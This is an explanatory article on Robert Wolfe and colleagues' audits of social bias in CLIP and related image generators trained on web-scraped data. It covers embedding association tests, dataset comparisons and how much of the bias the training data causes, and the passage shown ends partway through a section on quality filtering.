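# Robert Wolfe's argument about web-scraped data and the auditing of multimodal foundation models

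## What does Robert Wolfe argue about training AI on data scraped from the web?

Robert Wolfe is an information scientist who studies the reliability and social biases of general-purpose AI models. Between 2022 and 2024 he was first author of a series of papers on CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pretraining), OpenAI's 2021 method for matching images with text. Wolfe and his co-authors argue that when developers train models like CLIP on web images and captions whose social content nobody has checked, the models absorb the stereotypes in them. Captioning tools, image search and image generators built on these models then show the same stereotypes.

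Wolfe's curriculum vitae lists two degrees in English literature. Wolfe turned to computer science in 2019, with a master's at George Washington University under Aylin Caliskan, who had earlier developed tests for human-like bias in language models. Wolfe then did a doctorate in information science at the University of Washington from 2021 to 2025, co-chaired by Bill Howe and Alexis Hiniker. Caliskan co-wrote the CLIP bias papers of 2022 and 2023, and Howe co-wrote those of 2023 and 2024. Wolfe has taught at Rutgers since 2025, as an Assistant Professor of Library and Information Science according to Rutgers University's *Robert Wolfe* page. Wolfe makes the argument across these joint papers rather than in one essay, and it belongs to the co-authors as much as to Wolfe.

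### How CLIP learns from captions

Older computer vision systems learned from photographs that people had sorted by hand into a fixed list of categories. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, instead trained a model on images and the text that accompanied them online. Its image encoder turns a picture into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, and its text encoder turns a caption into an embedding of the same length. Cosine similarity then measures how closely the two embeddings point in the same direction.

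For each training batch of N image-caption pairs, the system computes all N × N similarities between images and captions, then adjusts both encoders to raise the similarity of the N true pairs and lower that of the N² − N mismatched ones. OpenAI used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each image was compared with its own caption and 32,767 wrong ones.

A batch of three, with made-up similarities, is enough to show what this means for pictures of people:

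| | "gorgeous blonde in a lab coat" | "chemist at work in the laboratory" | "dog on the beach" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of a woman at a lab bench | 0.30 (raise) | 0.25 (lower) | 0.10 (lower) |
| Photo of a man at a lab bench | 0.22 (lower) | 0.33 (raise) | 0.08 (lower) |
| Photo of a dog by the sea | 0.05 (lower) | 0.06 (lower) | 0.35 (raise) |

For the woman's photo, the procedure divides each similarity by a "temperature", which OpenAI started at 0.07, and converts the row into probabilities. The probability of the true caption is

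p = e^(0.30/0.07) / (e^(0.30/0.07) + e^(0.25/0.07) + e^(0.10/0.07)) ≈ 0.65

and the penalty is −ln p, about 0.44, which shrinks towards zero as p approaches 1. The procedure does the same for every row, then for every column (each caption picking among the photos), and averages the two.

The caption in the middle cell of the top row, "Chemist at work in the laboratory", may be true of the woman, but it came with a different picture, so training pushes the two apart. One batch has little effect. OpenAI went through its data 32 times, for 12.8 billion image views in all, and over that many views odd captions average out while regularities remain. If captions across the web tend to describe women by their looks and men by their jobs, the encoders can reduce the penalty by placing pictures of women nearer to words for looks and further from words for jobs. The training contains no other source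 of information about people, and nothing in it marks a caption as unfair or incomplete.

After training, anyone can use CLIP "zero-shot", meaning on a new task with no further training. The user writes some labels, usually in the form "a photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the label whose embedding lies closest to the image's. CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy this way on ImageNet, a standard photo-recognition test, without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training examples. A shop owner can also type in "shoplifter", an example Radford and colleagues raise, and CLIP will return a score for it. Because CLIP ranks labels by their similarity to the image, a skew in the embeddings also skews the results a zero-shot user is likely to get. Wolfe, Yang and colleagues (2023) rely on this in *Contrastive Language-Vision AI Models Pretrained on Web-Scraped Multimodal Data*, a study of how such models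 sexually objectify women and girls.

### Where the pictures and captions came from

OpenAI built WebImageText (WIT), the training set for CLIP, because the good hand-labelled collections were too small. Two of the main ones had roughly 100,000 training photos each. Radford and colleagues drew up about 500,000 search queries, starting with every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia and adding common word pairs, the titles of frequently searched articles and entries from WordNet, a lexical database. They collected image-text pairs whose text contained one of the queries, up to 20,000 per query, and ended with 400 million. The cap spreads the set over many subjects but doesn't affect how the captions describe people. Radford and colleagues call the pairs "unfiltered and uncurated" and say that CLIP models learn many social biases as a result.

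OpenAI did not release WIT. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) notes that most attempts to reproduce CLIP therefore rely on open datasets, especially those of the organisation LAION. Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) describe the first large one in *LAION-400M*. They started from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and extracted the images that came with alt-text, the description a web author attaches for screen readers and search engines. They removed duplicates and any pairs with fewer than five characters of text or less than 5 kilobytes of image. Then they used OpenAI's CLIP to compare the image and text in each remaining pair, and discarded pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.3, a cut-off they chose by inspecting examples.

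In *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) used the same method on a larger scale, with CLIP similarity cut-offs of 0.28 for English and 0.26 for other text. This step removed about 90% of some 50 billion pairs and left 5.85 billion, of which 2.32 billion are in English. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) describes the same filter in DataComp, a later dataset project that kept the top-scoring 30% of its pool.

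CLIP, which OpenAI had already described as socially biased, was therefore used to select the pairs that the next generation of models would learn from. The filter scores how well a text fits a picture, so a caption that repeats an association CLIP has learned should pass more easily than one that contradicts it, though the size of that effect would need to be measured. The LAION-5B team acknowledged that by using CLIP "we also incur its flaws and model biases". They used CLIP embeddings to filter out illegal content, but they only tagged potentially offensive pairs and let users decide whether to keep them. They recommended the dataset for academic research only. Their paper also reports that subsets of it had been used to train Stable Diffusion, a publicly available image generator.

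### What OpenAI had already reported

OpenAI's researchers found social bias in CLIP before Wolfe and co-authors did. They reported their tests in the original CLIP paper and published them again, with more discussion, in *Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, 2021).

In one test they gave CLIP 10,000 faces from FairFace, an image set designed to balance race, gender and age. They added seven non-human or crime-related labels to the demographic ones, including "gorilla", "thief" and "suspicious person". CLIP assigned a non-human label to 4.9% of the images. The rate was about 14% for images of Black people and under 8% for every other racial group. CLIP assigned crime-related labels to 16.5% of the images of men and 9.8% of the images of women. It assigned them to 24.9% of White faces, 24.4% of Indian faces and 16.4% of Black faces, contrary to the stereotype that links Black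 people with crime.

A second test used photographs of members of the US Congress. When the researchers included labels that CLIP gave a low probability, "nanny" and "housekeeper" appeared for women and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men. With a stricter threshold, the top labels for both were words like "lawmaker". CLIP also applied words about hair and appearance more often to women, and "executive" and "doctor" more often to men.

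One result complicates any argument that blames bias on training data alone. The model had put people under 20 in the crime and non-human categories unusually often, so Agarwal and colleagues added a "child" label and ran the test again. With the same model and training data, the share of people aged 10 to 19 in those categories fell from 29.5% to 14.7%. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that "class design", the choice of labels, affects how bias shows up, as do training data and the threshold for accepting a label. They also concluded that accuracy scores alone cannot settle whether a model is fit to deploy, and that people need to study such models in their intended setting first.

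By the end of 2021, OpenAI had publicly linked CLIP's biases to its uncurated data. Wolfe and co-authors added experiments modelled on studies of human prejudice and traced the biases into other software.

### Why one encoder matters to many products

OpenAI kept the data private but released the trained models, and other developers built on them. In *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI*, Wolfe and Caliskan (2022) report that people downloaded one version of CLIP more than a million times from a single software library in the month before April 26, 2022.

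In image search, the simplest use of CLIP, the system embeds the query and the images, then ranks the images by their similarity to the query. Wolfe, Yang and colleagues describe several ways that image generators use CLIP. VQGAN-CLIP pairs an image-generating network with CLIP and repeatedly adjusts the image to increase its similarity to the prompt, so CLIP's associations steer every step. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 produces images from CLIP's embedding space. The version of Stable Diffusion they tested uses only CLIP's text encoder, which converts the prompt into numbers that guide image generation.

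The difference matters when tracing the source of a skewed image from Stable Diffusion. The skew could come from CLIP's text encoder, which was trained on WIT, or from the generator's own training on LAION's image-text pairs. Both datasets were scraped from the web.

### The argument in five steps

Put together from the papers, the argument goes like this:

1. Captions on the web record the stereotypes of the societies that produce them.
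2. Contrastive training rewards a model for reproducing the associations in its captions, stereotypes included.
3. Automatic collection does not remove those associations, because queries and similarity filters select for subject and fit.
4. Systems built on the model inherit them.
5. Developers should therefore document and curate the data, and examine the models before putting them to general use.

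Most of the experiments examine finished models and what applications inherit from them. Wolfe and co-authors measured which groups of images lie closer to which words in these models, then checked whether applications showed the same associations, which they mostly did. The evidence for inheritance is a little narrower than it looks, though. *American == White in Multimodal Language-and-Image AI* (Wolfe and Caliskan, 2022) tested question answering, captioning and image generation, but only the image generator used CLIP. The other two tests used BLIP, a separate model with its own training. The later objectification study gives stronger evidence because its captioner and both its generators use CLIP directly.

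The claims about data are mostly inferences. It follows from the objective of contrastive training that a model is rewarded for matching the captions. How much a lopsided set of captions skews a model is an empirical question, and in the 2022 and 2023 papers Wolfe and co-authors examined existing models without training new ones on altered data. For stereotypes in the captions themselves, they rely on earlier research, including an audit that found pornographic images and misogynistic text in LAION-400M. They could not inspect WIT. *American == White* concedes that it did not thoroughly evaluate the training data. *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI* says it is unclear how far OpenAI had filtered CLIP's data for such content, although OpenAI's description of the data as "unfiltered" partly answers that question.

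Eight of the nine models in the objectification study came from OpenAI and were trained on WIT. The ninth, OpenCLIP, was trained on LAION-400M and showed much the same biases, so the findings do not depend on a quirk of OpenAI's dataset. But both datasets are web scrapes, and LAION-400M was filtered using CLIP, so they are not fully independent. The study also had no model trained on curated data for comparison. Later research examines the role of training data more directly. Wolfe and co-authors compared 43 CLIP models in 2024, *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) covers more than 100, and *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) labels the people in that dataset.

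The recommendation to curate training data assumes that curation works at this scale and leaves a useful model, but evidence of bias in web-scraped data doesn't establish either. Wolfe, Yang and colleagues claim only that documenting, curating and preprocessing datasets "may help" to stop bias from spreading, and they also mention corrections after training and possible regulation. The LAION-5B team said that curating their dataset for widespread use was beyond the scope of a single research paper.

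## What biases did the audits find, and do they reach applications?

Much of Wolfe and co-authors' evidence about CLIP comes from the embedding association test (EAT). Caliskan and two colleagues introduced the original version, for word embeddings, in 2017. They modelled it on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people pair, for example, names with pleasant or unpleasant words. The EAT measures cosine similarities between embeddings instead of reaction times.

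### How the test turns similarities into a score

An EAT on CLIP needs two groups of images, X and Y, and two sets of texts, A and B. For each image w, the researcher takes its average cosine similarity to the texts in A and subtracts its average similarity to the texts in B:

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

The effect size compares these differences between the two groups of images:

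d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over all the images)

In an invented example, X contains two images with s values of 0.03 and 0.01, and Y contains two with 0.00 and −0.02. The group means are 0.02 and −0.01, so the gap is 0.03. The sample standard deviation of all four values is √(0.0013/3) ≈ 0.0208. Dividing the gap by this deviation gives d ≈ 1.44, far above the 0.8 that researchers conventionally call large.

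Cosine similarity runs from −1 to 1, so a gap of 0.03 is small. The effect size is large only because the four values are so close together. If each value were a tenth as big, d would still be 1.44. A high d therefore means that the two groups hardly overlap, but it doesn't measure the size of the gap between them. Small gaps can still matter in zero-shot use, because a difference of 0.01 can decide which of two labels with nearly equal scores ranks first.

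Statistical significance takes a separate calculation. The usual method is to divide the images into two equal groups in every possible way and count how often the gap is at least as large as the real one. Four images can be divided in only six ways, and the real division has the largest gap, so p = 1/6, or about 0.17. An effect size of 1.44 from four images is therefore not significant at the usual 0.05 threshold.

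### Emotion and occupation in nine CLIP models

In psychological experiments, people attribute fewer emotions and thoughts to women they see in a sexualised way. In their 2023 study of objectification, Wolfe and colleagues looked for the same pattern in nine CLIP models. They used SOBEM, a research database with 28 photographs of each of 10 white women. Each woman posed both clothed and partly clothed, with a neutral expression and with strong and subtle expressions of anger, sadness and happiness.

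Each test compared 20 photographs of clothed women with 20 of the same women partly clothed. It used two otherwise identical sets of texts, one that named the emotion ("angry woman") and one that did not ("woman"). A positive d means that the photographs of clothed women were more closely associated with the texts naming the emotion, relative to the texts without it.

Another test compared professional women with professional men. The researchers collected 20 photographs of female scientists and 20 of male scientists from Google Images, then did the same for doctors and chief executives, leaving out sexually suggestive pictures. They tested whether the photographs were more closely associated with sexual descriptions of a person or with job titles. Here a positive d means the women's photographs were more closely associated with the sexual descriptions, relative to the job titles, than the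 men's were.

The table gives the effect sizes that Wolfe and colleagues reported, using the strong expressions for the emotion tests. An asterisk marks p < 0.05. ViT and RN are two image encoder designs.

| Model | Anger | Sadness | Happiness | Science | Medicine | Business |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 1.09* | 0.95* | 0.22 | 0.60* | 0.37 | 1.03* |
| ViT-B/16 | 1.26* | 0.51* | 0.68* | 0.11 | 0.79* | 0.76* |
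| ViT-L/14 | 0.26 | 0.33 | −1.08* | −0.07 | 1.11* | 0.68* |
| RN50 | 0.70* | 0.44 | −0.24 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 1.20* |
| RN101 | 1.11* | 0.96* | −0.29 | 0.65* | 0.99* | 1.20* |
| RN50x4 | 0.29 | −0.06 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.88* | 1.13* |
| RN50x16 | 1.26* | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 1.02* | 0.80* |
| RN50x64 | 1.06* | 0.63* | −0.13 | −0.06 | 0.66* | 0.32 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 1.37* | 1.61* | 1.26* | 0.62* | 0.86* | 0.89* |

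Anger has the most consistent results of the three emotions, with significant effects in seven of nine models, compared with five for sadness. Happiness shows no general pattern. Only two models have a significant effect in the expected direction, and ViT-L/14 has a large effect in the opposite direction. ViT-L/14 and RN50x4 have no significant effect in the expected direction for any emotion, whether the expression is strong or subtle. The paper's text reports large effects for both strong and subtle anger in six models, but its table supports only five, because RN101 scored 0.78 for subtle anger.

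Wolfe and colleagues suggest that happy photographs are so common online that CLIP treats happiness as the default. They also suggest that the word "happy" may describe the person looking at the picture. Both ideas are plausible, but neither explains why two of the nine models also showed no effect for anger or sadness.

For occupation, the table matches the paper's own count. The association is significant in eight models for business, seven for medicine and three for science. Across both experiments, including the subtle expressions, 45 of the 81 tests were significant. Chance alone would produce about four, so it doesn't account for the results, though the bias varies a good deal with the model and the subject.

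### From the encoder to captions and pictures

To test whether an application shows the same bias, Wolfe and colleagues ran the SOBEM photographs through Antarctic Captions. This program uses CLIP to choose words and phrases that fit an image, has a language model write captions from them, and uses CLIP again to rank the captions. The researchers generated 1,000 captions per photograph and counted the words for the emotion the woman was expressing. Those words appeared less than half as often when the woman was partly clothed.

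This fits the EAT result for anger and sadness in ViT-B/32, the CLIP model behind the captions, but fits less well for happiness. The captions also mentioned happiness less often for partly clothed women, although the EAT had found no significant effect for that emotion in the same model. One possible reason is that captions have limited room, so a mention of unusual clothing may replace one of the face. The researchers' saliency maps, which estimate the parts of an image that most affect CLIP's score, are consistent with this. On average, they highlighted only the face in pictures of clothed women, but both the face and chest in pictures of partly clothed women.

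The researchers also tested two image generators, VQGAN-CLIP and Stable Diffusion, with non-sexual prompts about teenage girls and boys. They used an automatic classifier to measure what share of the images was sexualised. The rate for girls reached 73% with VQGAN-CLIP and 42% with Stable Diffusion, while the rate for boys never went above 9% with either.

These rates depend on the classifier, so two researchers checked it by rating 200 of the VQGAN-CLIP images themselves, all for age 18. One judged 75% of the female images and 9% of the male images to be sexualised, and the other judged 88% and 12%. The classifier had flagged 47% and 3%. At that age, then, it undercounted sexualised images of both sexes but exaggerated the ratio between them, at roughly 16 to 1 compared with the raters' 8 to 1 and 7 to 1. The disparity is very large on any of these counts. The check did not cover Stable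 Diffusion's output.

Stable Diffusion also shows why an EAT result should not be treated as a direct prediction of a generator's behaviour. It uses the text encoder from ViT-L/14, the model that showed no significant effect for anger or sadness and a reversed effect for happiness, yet Stable Diffusion's output was still heavily skewed by sex. The emotion test may measure something else, or the skew may come from the generator's own training.

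### Who counts as a "person", and as an "American"

Two earlier studies looked at what a model treats as the default. Linguists call a word "marked" when it carries an extra label, as "lioness" does beside "lion". In *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI*, Wolfe and Caliskan tested whether CLIP matched FairFace photographs, which OpenAI had also used, to "a photo of a person" or to a label that added a race or ethnicity. CLIP matched 47.9% of white faces to the plain "person" label, compared with less than 17% for every other group and less than 1.5% for East Asian, Southeast Asian and Indian faces.

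With gender labels instead, CLIP chose "person" for 26.7% of men and 15.2% of women. With age labels, it chose "person" for more than half of people in their thirties but only 6.7% of those over 70. None of these labels is an insult, so their effect would be subtler. A search for "person" would tend to favour white faces, and a caption would be more likely to mention race when the subject is not white.

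*American == White*, the other 2022 study by Wolfe and Caliskan, used the Chicago Face Database, whose volunteers were all recruited in the United States and stated their own race. In an EAT comparing words such as "we" and "ours" with "they" and "theirs", all three models tested associated "we" words more with white faces than with Asian faces (d between 0.46 and 0.64). The other comparisons were mixed. CLIP showed no difference between white and Black faces (d = −0.01), and SLIP, a similar model trained on far fewer images, associated "we" words more with Latino faces than with white ones.

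The results were starker in the applications. When asked whether the person in each photograph was American, BLIP's question-answering system answered yes for 96.7% of white people, 68.5% of Black people, 61.1% of Latino people and 2.8% of Asian people. BLIP is separate from CLIP, so this is evidence about models beyond CLIP.

For image generation, Wolfe and Caliskan started VQGAN-CLIP from each photograph and had it alter the image to match "an American person". They measured the brightness of a patch of forehead as a stand-in for skin tone. Brightness rose by 35% for Black people, 20.4% for Latino people, 15.7% for white people and 13% for Asian people. Because it rose for white people too, part of the change may be a general tendency to brighten faces. The much larger rise for Black people is harder to explain this way, although darker skin also has more room to brighten.

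### How far to trust the measurements

The biggest limitation of the emotion experiment is that SOBEM has no male counterpart, so the test cannot show whether partial clothing weakens CLIP's recognition of emotion only in women or in people generally. Wolfe and colleagues acknowledge this and point to the generators, whose results differed clearly between girls and boys. That supports their wider claim about objectification but doesn't replace the missing comparison with men in this experiment. All ten women were white, and each set of 20 photographs showed every woman twice, with different hairstyles, so the evidence comes from fewer people than the number of photographs suggests.

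The occupation test does include men, but it relies on 20 web photographs per group, and web photographs of women and men also differ in their objects and backgrounds. In *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025) examined four sets of photographs commonly used to measure gender bias. They trained a classifier to guess a person's gender using only a list of the objects in the picture, and it was right 71% to 81% of the time, depending on the set. Using only the backgrounds, with the person blacked out, gave 58% to 66% accuracy, compared with 50% for random guessing.

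They then made small changes to the photographs and remeasured how strongly CLIP favoured one gender when retrieving images for neutral prompts such as "a photo of a doctor". On one of the four sets, slightly blurring the backgrounds changed ViT-B/32's bias score by 43%, and blurring them more changed it by 51%. Such changes could also alter which model ranked as least biased.

SOBEM is fairly safe from this problem, because the same women pose in the same way in both conditions. The photographs of professionals are more vulnerable to it. If Google's photographs of female chief executives tended to have different settings from those of male ones, the settings could account for part of the effect size. Hirota and colleagues' work is a reason to treat an effect of 0.66 or 0.80 as approximate, but not to think the true bias is smaller, because they did not test those photographs and measured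 the size of the changes without regard to direction.

The results can also depend on how the prompt is worded, as Wolfe and Caliskan concede. The 2023 study reduced this risk by putting every phrase into five templates, such as "a photo of a …", but all five are worded similarly.

Another problem with the formula is that the effect size stays the same when every value shifts by the same amount. If 0.02 is added to every value in the earlier example, X has 0.05 and 0.03 and Y has 0.02 and 0.00. The effect size is still 1.44, but neither group now leans towards B. In the occupation test, a high d could therefore mean that women's photographs lie closer to the sexual descriptions than to the job titles, but it could equally mean that both sexes' photographs lie closer to the job titles, the men's more so. The second finding would be much milder, and the published scores cannot be used to tell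 the two apart.

Wolfe, Hiniker and Howe (2024), in *ML-EAT*, proposed a remedy for this ambiguity, which they illustrate with an older test on young and old people's names. Their multilevel test reports three things:

- the usual d for the two groups together
- a separate effect size for each group
- the association of each group with each set of texts on its own

Each group can lean towards A, towards B or towards neither, which makes nine possible patterns, whereas the ordinary test gives one number. The third level also helps identify cases where cosine similarity is a poor measure.

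Language models' embeddings often bunch together in one direction, so even unrelated words have similar embeddings. In GPT-2, an older language model, the average cosine similarity between randomly chosen embeddings is 0.997. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026) note in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* that ML-EAT can detect this problem but does not correct it. Their own method rescales the embeddings so that they vary equally in every direction. When they applied it to 70 combinations of model and test, more than 30% of the results gained or lost statistical significance, and some effect sizes rose while others fell.

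All seven of their models handle only text, so the 30% figure doesn't transfer directly to CLIP. The uncorrected scores are also worth keeping for CLIP because zero-shot classifiers and search tools rank by raw cosine similarities, distortions included, and those rankings affect users. Rescaling may show more accurately what CLIP has learned, but it is a less direct guide to how CLIP will behave in these applications.

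### Image retrieval and newer generators

Critics of EATs have also argued that the scores predict an application's behaviour poorly. Several studies of language models found only a weak link between bias in the embeddings and bias in the finished system. In *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025) point out that the systems in those studies had been trained further, which can introduce new associations. They tested zero-shot retrieval instead, using two CLIP models and BLIP-2.

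In one experiment, they took 1,000 face images for each of six groups defined by race and gender. They scored each image by how much closer it was to 25 very positive words than to 25 very negative ones. They then had the model retrieve the 500 best-matching texts for each image from a list built on about 20,000 words, averaged how positive those words were, and checked whether images with lower scores also retrieved more negative words. Over 114 analyses of this general kind, the average rank correlation was 0.83, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

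Some of that agreement comes from the design, because the score and the retrieval both use the same model's cosine similarities and, in this experiment, the same word list. Ghate and colleagues reply that the link is not automatic, because its strength varies between groups. In one experiment with BLIP-2, the strength was 0.86 for white women and 0.51 for Asian men. Of their 114 analyses, 42 were baselines that tested whether simple signals unrelated to social bias carried over. The averages for the four bias experiments ranged from 0.78 to 0.91, so leaving out the baselines hardly changes the result.

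The authors say they have not fully established causation. Still, their study is better evidence on this point than the 2023 captions, because it follows the association image by image and covers several groups and models. It supports Wolfe's claim about inheritance for systems that use an encoder unchanged. For systems that developers train further, the earlier studies suggest that an EAT on the encoder is a weak guide to their bias.

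The generators in Wolfe's studies are now old. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) tested two newer commercial ones, Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, as available on January 28, 2026. Balestri generated 3,200 photorealistic images from four neutral descriptions, such as "a person" and "someone". Software that estimates race from faces classified 96.4% of the images as white, and the share was almost the same for both generators.

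Gemini produced women 93.7% of the time, while GPT Image produced men 70.6% of the time. GPT Image's results varied greatly with the wording of the prompt. It produced men 99.2% of the time for "a human being" and women 72.5% of the time for "someone".

The race figures come from an automated classifier, which Balestri treats as a consistent proxy rather than the truth. For Gemini, the label "white" also covered a fairly wide range of skin tones. Even so, a figure of 96% leaves little doubt about the default, which matches the one Wolfe and Caliskan found in CLIP four years earlier. The opposite results for gender are harder to explain by a shared bias in web data, and suggest that each company's own choices also matter. Balestri studied only the two systems' output, so it is unclear from the counts whether the defaults come from the training images, a text encoder or later tuning.

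## Is the training data the cause?

An audit of a finished model can show that a bias exists, but not where it came from. The bias could come from the image-text pairs or from the contrastive objective, which might exaggerate a mild tendency in the data. The design and size of the encoders also affect what a model learns, and developers often tune models further after the main training.

The cleanest test would be to train the same model several times and change only the data. Few researchers can afford this, so most compare models that other groups have already trained. These comparisons are good evidence that the choice of dataset affects a model's biases. They are weaker evidence that a lack of curation causes those biases, because there were hardly any datasets curated for their social content to compare.

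### One closely matched pair

*Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* (2024), an audit of four CLIP models, offers pretraining data as a potential explanation for OpenCLIP's biases. But the OpenCLIP model it tested has a much larger image encoder than the original CLIP it tested, as well as different data, so comparing the two doesn't separate the effect of the data from that of the encoder.

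The 2023 objectification study by Wolfe and co-authors includes a more closely matched pair of models. Its OpenCLIP model and one of its OpenAI models share the ViT-B/32 design, and *Evaluating the Fairness of Discriminative Foundation Models in Computer Vision* (2023) notes that OpenCLIP also has the same training objective. The main known difference is the data. For strong expressions of sadness, the effect size was 0.95 for the OpenAI model, trained on WIT, and 1.61 for OpenCLIP, trained on LAION-400M.

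That gap is some evidence that LAION's data produced a stronger bias, but not enough to establish it. For subtle sadness, Wolfe and colleagues reported almost identical scores, 1.42 and 1.50, and in the test of business leaders the WIT model scored higher. The two models also came from single training runs by different teams, and a second run on the same data might have scored differently. OpenAI's eight models share a dataset, yet their effect sizes for strong sadness range from −0.06 to 0.96, a wider spread than the gap between the matched pair.

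One of the eight models, ViT-L/14, showed no significant effect for anger or sadness, so training on WIT alone isn't enough to produce the emotion bias. Stable Diffusion uses that model's text encoder. Its skew could come from its own LAION training data, but the experiment did not vary that data.

### Wolfe's test of dataset size

*Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* (Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues, 2024) studied 43 CLIP models that were better suited to this question. Another research group had trained 29 of them on LAION datasets of about 80 million, 400 million and 2 billion image-text pairs, to study how performance improves with scale. The rest were OpenAI's nine models and five "FaceCLIP" models, which are OpenAI models that other researchers had trained further on pictures of faces.

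The researchers tested the models on 1,004 computer-generated faces from the psychological dataset One Million Impressions. At least 30 people had rated each face for 34 attributes, ranging from age and hair colour to trustworthiness. For each attribute, the researchers wrote a pair of prompts, such as "a photo of someone who is trustworthy" and "a photo of someone who is devious". A face's score was its cosine similarity to the first prompt minus its similarity to the second. The researchers then used a rank correlation to compare the order of the faces by this score with their order by human rating.

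The table shows the average correlation for some of the attributes, by the number of training pairs.

| Attribute | 80 million | 400 million | 2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Age | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Attractive | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Gay | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Smug | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| Trustworthy | −0.06 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Godly | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Liberal | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.14 |

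Trustworthiness is the most interesting row. Nobody can tell from a face whether a person is trustworthy, and these faces don't belong to real people, so a model that agrees with the raters has learned something like a shared human prejudice. Agreement is close to zero except in models trained on the largest dataset. Part of that agreement may have a less sinister cause, though. In one model trained on 2 billion pairs, scores for trustworthiness went together with scores for happiness, whereas in the human ratings they went with cuteness, so the model might partly be responding to smiles.

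Wolfe and colleagues say more generally that human-like impressions of invisible traits emerge only with the largest dataset. The results for trustworthiness fit this claim, but the correlation for sexuality was already 0.30 with the smallest dataset, and the correlations for "godly" and "liberal" fell slightly with the largest.

To separate the possible influences, they ran a regression on 27 of the models, which cover every combination of three encoder designs, three dataset sizes and three lengths of training. Each model had 34 attributes, which gave 918 correlations to predict. A t value is an estimated effect divided by its standard error, and a value beyond about 2 usually counts as significant. The strongest predictor was how well the human raters agreed about an attribute (t = 25.47). Dataset size was also significant (t = 4.48), while model size and length of training were not. These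 t values are probably somewhat inflated, because the same 34 attributes recur in every model, so the 918 results are not independent.

The effect of dataset size is clear but small. Going from the smallest dataset to the largest adds about 0.08 to the predicted correlation.

The result for model size, which Wolfe and colleagues cite as a sign that the bias comes from the data, is weak evidence. The estimated effect of image-encoder size has a standard error of about 3.7, although the correlations it is supposed to explain can only lie between −1 and 1. A regression this imprecise could hardly have detected any plausible effect. It is probably imprecise because it treats the sizes of the image and text encoders as separate influences, when the two rise together across only three designs.

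Human agreement also has a fairly ordinary explanation, which is that people agree most about what they can see, such as age, hair colour or whether someone is outdoors. A model that recognises these things will match the raters without being prejudiced, and more training data should help it do so. The rise for age from 0.73 to 0.84 is better described as improved recognition than as growing bias. The regression mixes these visible attributes with trustworthiness and attractiveness, so its coefficient for dataset size does not measure only the growth of social bias.

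This comparison is still the best causal evidence in Wolfe's own work, since one group trained all 27 models to a common plan. But all three datasets are uncurated, and the smallest is a subset of the largest, so the comparison varies the amount of web data but not its curation. Wolfe and colleagues conclude that general-purpose CLIP models will need "significant dataset curation", but they did not test curation.

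They also looked for the same impressions in three Stable Diffusion models. By their measure, people in SDXL-Turbo's images looked more dominant, attractive and electable when the prompt asked for a white person than when it asked for a Black person. But SDXL-Turbo reproduced trustworthiness worst of all the attributes, with an accuracy score (F1) of 0.12 out of 1. An association that appears in CLIP models as their data grows may not appear in a generator built on CLIP.

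### Changing the dataset

A larger web dataset may differ in content as well as size. Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps*, ran a hate-speech detector on 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from the English part of LAION-5B. It flagged a share nearly 12% higher in the larger dataset. They then compared models of the same size and design trained on the two datasets by having each match photographs of faces with "human being" or one of seven offensive labels. With the larger dataset, the tendency to choose "human being" halved, while the tendency to choose "criminal" doubled for Black women and rose fivefold for Black men.

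Because the design stayed the same, the data is the most likely cause of the change. But the comparison can't separate the effect of more pairs from that of somewhat nastier ones, and the size of the change may depend on those eight labels.

Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025), in *Data Matters Most*, also found that OpenCLIP became more biased when its LAION data grew from 400 million to 2 billion pairs. They then compared CLIP with OpenCLIP at matched model and data sizes, a more systematic version of the 2023 pairing. Using LAION instead of OpenAI's data made the models fairer on gender but increased racial skew.

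That doesn't fit well with the 2023 scores, where the LAION model often showed the stronger bias against women. Which dataset is more biased seems to depend on the group and the test. Larger encoders had less gender skew than smaller ones when trained on OpenAI's data, but more gender and racial skew when trained on LAION's. Al Sahili and colleagues conclude that data source is the main driver of these patterns, and their design supports this better than most. It still can't identify which feature of the data is responsible, particularly because WIT is not public.

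The widest survey, *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, covers 131 CLIP models trained on 26 datasets. Caliskan co-wrote it, so it is not fully independent of Wolfe's work. The researchers ran 26 EATs on each model to see which groups lie closer to pleasant words or pictures, then predicted the 3,406 effect sizes with a regression. The dataset family was a significant predictor, but encoder design, model size and dataset size were not.

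The last of those results conflicts with the three studies that found more bias with more data, perhaps because the tests measure different things. The survey also compared few sizes of each dataset, so the effect of size is hard to separate from the effect of the dataset itself.

### Does quality filtering help?

The survey of 131 models used a regression to compare each dataset family with CC12M, a small dataset that the researchers expected to produce the least bias. On average, effect sizes were 0.33 higher for models trained on LAION data and 0.35 higher for those trained on WIT. The largest difference, 0.61, was for DFN, whose builders trained a neural network to select high-quality pairs. The researchers conclude that filtering designed to improve a model's accuracy tends to go with more bias.

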